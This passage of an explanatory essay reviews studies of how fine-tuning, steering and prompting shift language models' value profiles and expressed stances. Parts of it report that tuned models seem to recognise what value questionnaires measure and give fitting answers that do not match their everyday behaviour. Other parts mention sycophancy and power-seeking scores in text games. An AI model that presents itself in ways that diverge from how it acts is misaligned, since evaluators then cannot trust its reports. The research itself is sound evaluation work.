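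Nie and colleagues suspected that the wording of the statements was the cause. Three quarters of the conformity statements used words about restraint, such as "follow", "obey" and "rules", while statements about most other values tended to describe actions. When the researchers rewrote the conformity statements in more active terms and repeated the training, the verdict shift became positive in all three models, between 2 and 4. Rewriting statements about other values in less active terms had the reverse effect. For universalism in Qwen, the shift went from 14.6 to −11.8. Training a model to give a value the same low rating can therefore push its verdicts in either direction, depending on how the statements are worded.

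The verdict score also has a weakness, because a model that had simply become harsher would score high if the "cares little" verdict on most security posts is that the writer was in the wrong. One could check this by testing whether the model trained against security also gave harsher verdicts on posts unrelated to security.

The models also played text adventure games from a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI, with instructions to complete achievements and earn as many points as possible. After training against achievement, all three models scored 3 to 10 points lower. Training against power had no consistent effect. On the benchmark's measure of power-seeking, Llama's score rose, Falcon's fell and Qwen's didn't change.

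A lower game score could mean that a model gives less weight to achievement or that it has become worse at the game. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics fell by about 2 points at most, so the training probably didn't do serious damage. But Falcon and Llama also scored lower in the games after training against power, although nobody had trained those copies to rate achievement lower.

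### Do opposite values move too?

If the models' values worked like people's, training one value up should lower the values opposite it on the circle. Nie and colleagues trained some copies to give the target value a 6. Verdicts shifted much less than in the main experiment, perhaps because most ratings were already high and had little room to rise.

Neither version of the experiment shows what happened to the opposite values. Nie and colleagues trained the model to keep its other nine values at their baseline, and they report only how far those ratings moved, not in which direction. When Maio and colleagues raised the importance students gave to one value, the opposite value fell, although nobody had targeted it. Nie and colleagues' method discourages that kind of response.

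Better evidence comes from steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs instead of retraining it. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) compared seven steering methods by pushing a model towards one value and testing whether it chose answers expressing each of 19 others over neutral answers. Some methods find the direction to push in by comparing the model's activity on answers that express the value with its activity on answers that don't. These methods tended to raise neighbouring values on the circle relative to opposite ones. Other methods search for any adjustment that produces the desired answers. They moved the target value about as well, but their effects on the other values were almost unrelated to those values' positions on the circle.

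So a method can raise a model's score on one value without producing the trade-offs that Schwartz's theory predicts. Even where the circular pattern did appear, scores on the opposite values may not have fallen, because Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted average effects before looking for the pattern. An opposite value that rose less than average would then appear to have fallen.

In *Value Portrait*, steering GPT-4o towards power lowered its score for universalism by 1.10 and raised its score for achievement, a neighbour of power, by 0.49. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports that models steered towards two opposed values at once tended to favour one at the expense of the other.

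Abootorabi and colleagues also found that the model's steering directions for different values matched Schwartz's theoretical circle less closely after instruction tuning. With the best method, the match was 0.51 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and 0.33 in the instruction-tuned version. Training may therefore alter how a model represents the relations between values, whether or not it alters their ranking.

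### When stances shift during ordinary training

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) studied training closer to what companies normally do than teaching a model to rate security 1 out of 6. It followed four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference optimisation on pairs of answers in which one counts as better.

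At regular points during training, each model answered 550 questions on 11 contested topics, including abortion, immigration and climate change. GPT-4o judged to what extent each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers recorded how much the probability of each stance changed, and how early in training that probability came close to its highest or lowest point.

Large shifts came early in supervised fine-tuning. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and got close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, hardly increased the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15.

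The models picked up the stances in their training examples. In WildChat, 72 per cent of the relevant examples were neutral, while in Alpaca 67 per cent were supportive. People use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so a company that swapped one for the other could unintentionally change its model's answers about immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation on popular data sets changes stances very little, but their figures are more mixed. One method, SimPO, raised the probability of a supportive answer about climate change by 0.27, a bigger shift than Alpaca produced on immigration. Most shifts at this stage were smaller, though, and the researchers convincingly explain that this is because the better and the worse answer in the standard data usually take much the same stance.

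To test this, they created pairs of opposing answers to 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answer always counted as better, the training method DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO, which penalises a model for moving far from where it started, didn't raise it. The same preferences can therefore produce a large shift or none, depending on the training method.

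Bhatia and colleagues call these stances values, but they aren't values in Schwartz's sense. One person may support immigration out of concern for refugees, which is universalism, and another because it helps them get rich, which is power. Someone who learns a new fact about immigration can also change their stance without changing their priorities, just as Marta's priorities stayed the same when her inheritance made the contract less risky. A model that becomes more neutral may have learned only to avoid taking sides.

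The study does show that supervised fine-tuning can change a model's expressed opinions quickly. Its priorities may well shift at the same stage, but testing this would require measuring all ten values at each point in training. The models were also small by current standards, as were those in the survey-training experiment.

### A changed model or a role

A prompt can change a model's value profile without any training. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told seven models to imagine being, for example, a person who greatly values power, the same kind of prompt Rozen and colleagues had used in an earlier study. The combined PVQ answers again formed a value circle much like the human one. The prompted values also correlated with answers about charity, helpfulness and everyday habits in roughly the way they do in people.

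Most of these measures of behaviour were questionnaires too, so the models may only have been predicting how such a person would answer. The change also lasts only while the instruction stays in the conversation. If Marta played a reckless gambler in an amateur play, her lines wouldn't show that she had stopped caring about security. Nie and colleagues' training, by contrast, affects every conversation with the trained copy, without any instruction about values.

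Inside a model, values expressed with and without an instruction overlap but are not identical. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, researchers steered one Qwen model with its internal direction for each kind. On the PVQ, the direction for unprompted ("intrinsic") values raised the target value's score by 1.7 points on average, and the direction for prompted values raised it by 2.2.

They then removed from each direction the part it shared with the other. The remainder of the prompted direction still raised PVQ scores by 1.6 points, but the remainder of the intrinsic direction raised them by only 0.5. When the model answered the same items in its own words, the two remainders had almost the same effect, about 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. The fixed-choice questionnaire therefore seems especially sensitive to values that a model expresses because it was instructed to.

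Companies often place their own instructions before a user's first message, and rewriting those instructions may change a model's value profile without any retraining. A difference between two versions may therefore come from the instructions rather than from training.

### When only the questionnaire changes

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether instruction tuning changes questionnaire answers and ordinary replies in the same way. The researchers compared four base models with their tuned versions. Each model answered the PVQ, and the researchers calculated how likely it was to produce various replies to everyday queries. The replies came from the *Value Portrait* collection, which labels them using human ratings.

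Tuning changed both profiles, but the values that rose on the PVQ weren't the ones that rose in the replies. The similarity between the two sets of changes averaged −0.10, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. A mismatch between the two instruments doesn't easily explain this, because people's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they identified with.

Song and colleagues think that models recognise what a questionnaire is measuring. The models could usually identify the value behind a PVQ item, but almost never the value behind the everyday replies. After tuning, the value behind an item explained 61 per cent of the model's rating, up from 42 per cent. When they reworded the items to make the value less obvious, the share stayed at about 45 per cent. Tuning may therefore have taught the models to give suitable answers to recognisable questions about values.

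The replies are also an imperfect measure. Replies with the same value label were no more similar in probability than replies grouped at random, so tuning may have changed which style of reply a model favours rather than which values it favours.

Research on personality in language models has had similar results. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that instruction tuning makes models' descriptions of themselves stable and coherent, but that these descriptions only weakly predict behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that, for some statements about themselves, models that agreed more strongly behaved less in line with the statement.

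Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, predicted behaviour better with narrower questions. They asked 11 models about a specific task, such as a card game involving risk, and then gave them the task in the same conversation. In three of the four tasks, answers and behaviour correlated at 0.40 on average, about as strongly as in people. Broad personality traits predicted almost nothing. When the questions and the task came in separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what others say. Giving a model a persona made its answers more consistent between conversations but didn't make its behaviour match them. Schwartz's values are as broad as personality traits, so a value survey will probably be a poor predictor of any single choice.

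If researchers train a model to rate a value lower, its new survey profile is some evidence that its choices have changed, but they have to test those choices to learn how much. The evidence is weaker when a prompt changed the profile or when the profiles of two releases differ.

If training changes only a model's questionnaire answers, it has changed how the model describes itself. This matters to people who ask a chatbot what it values and to researchers who use its answers to predict its behavior. But if Marta described her two job offers to the old and new versions, both would recommend the same job.
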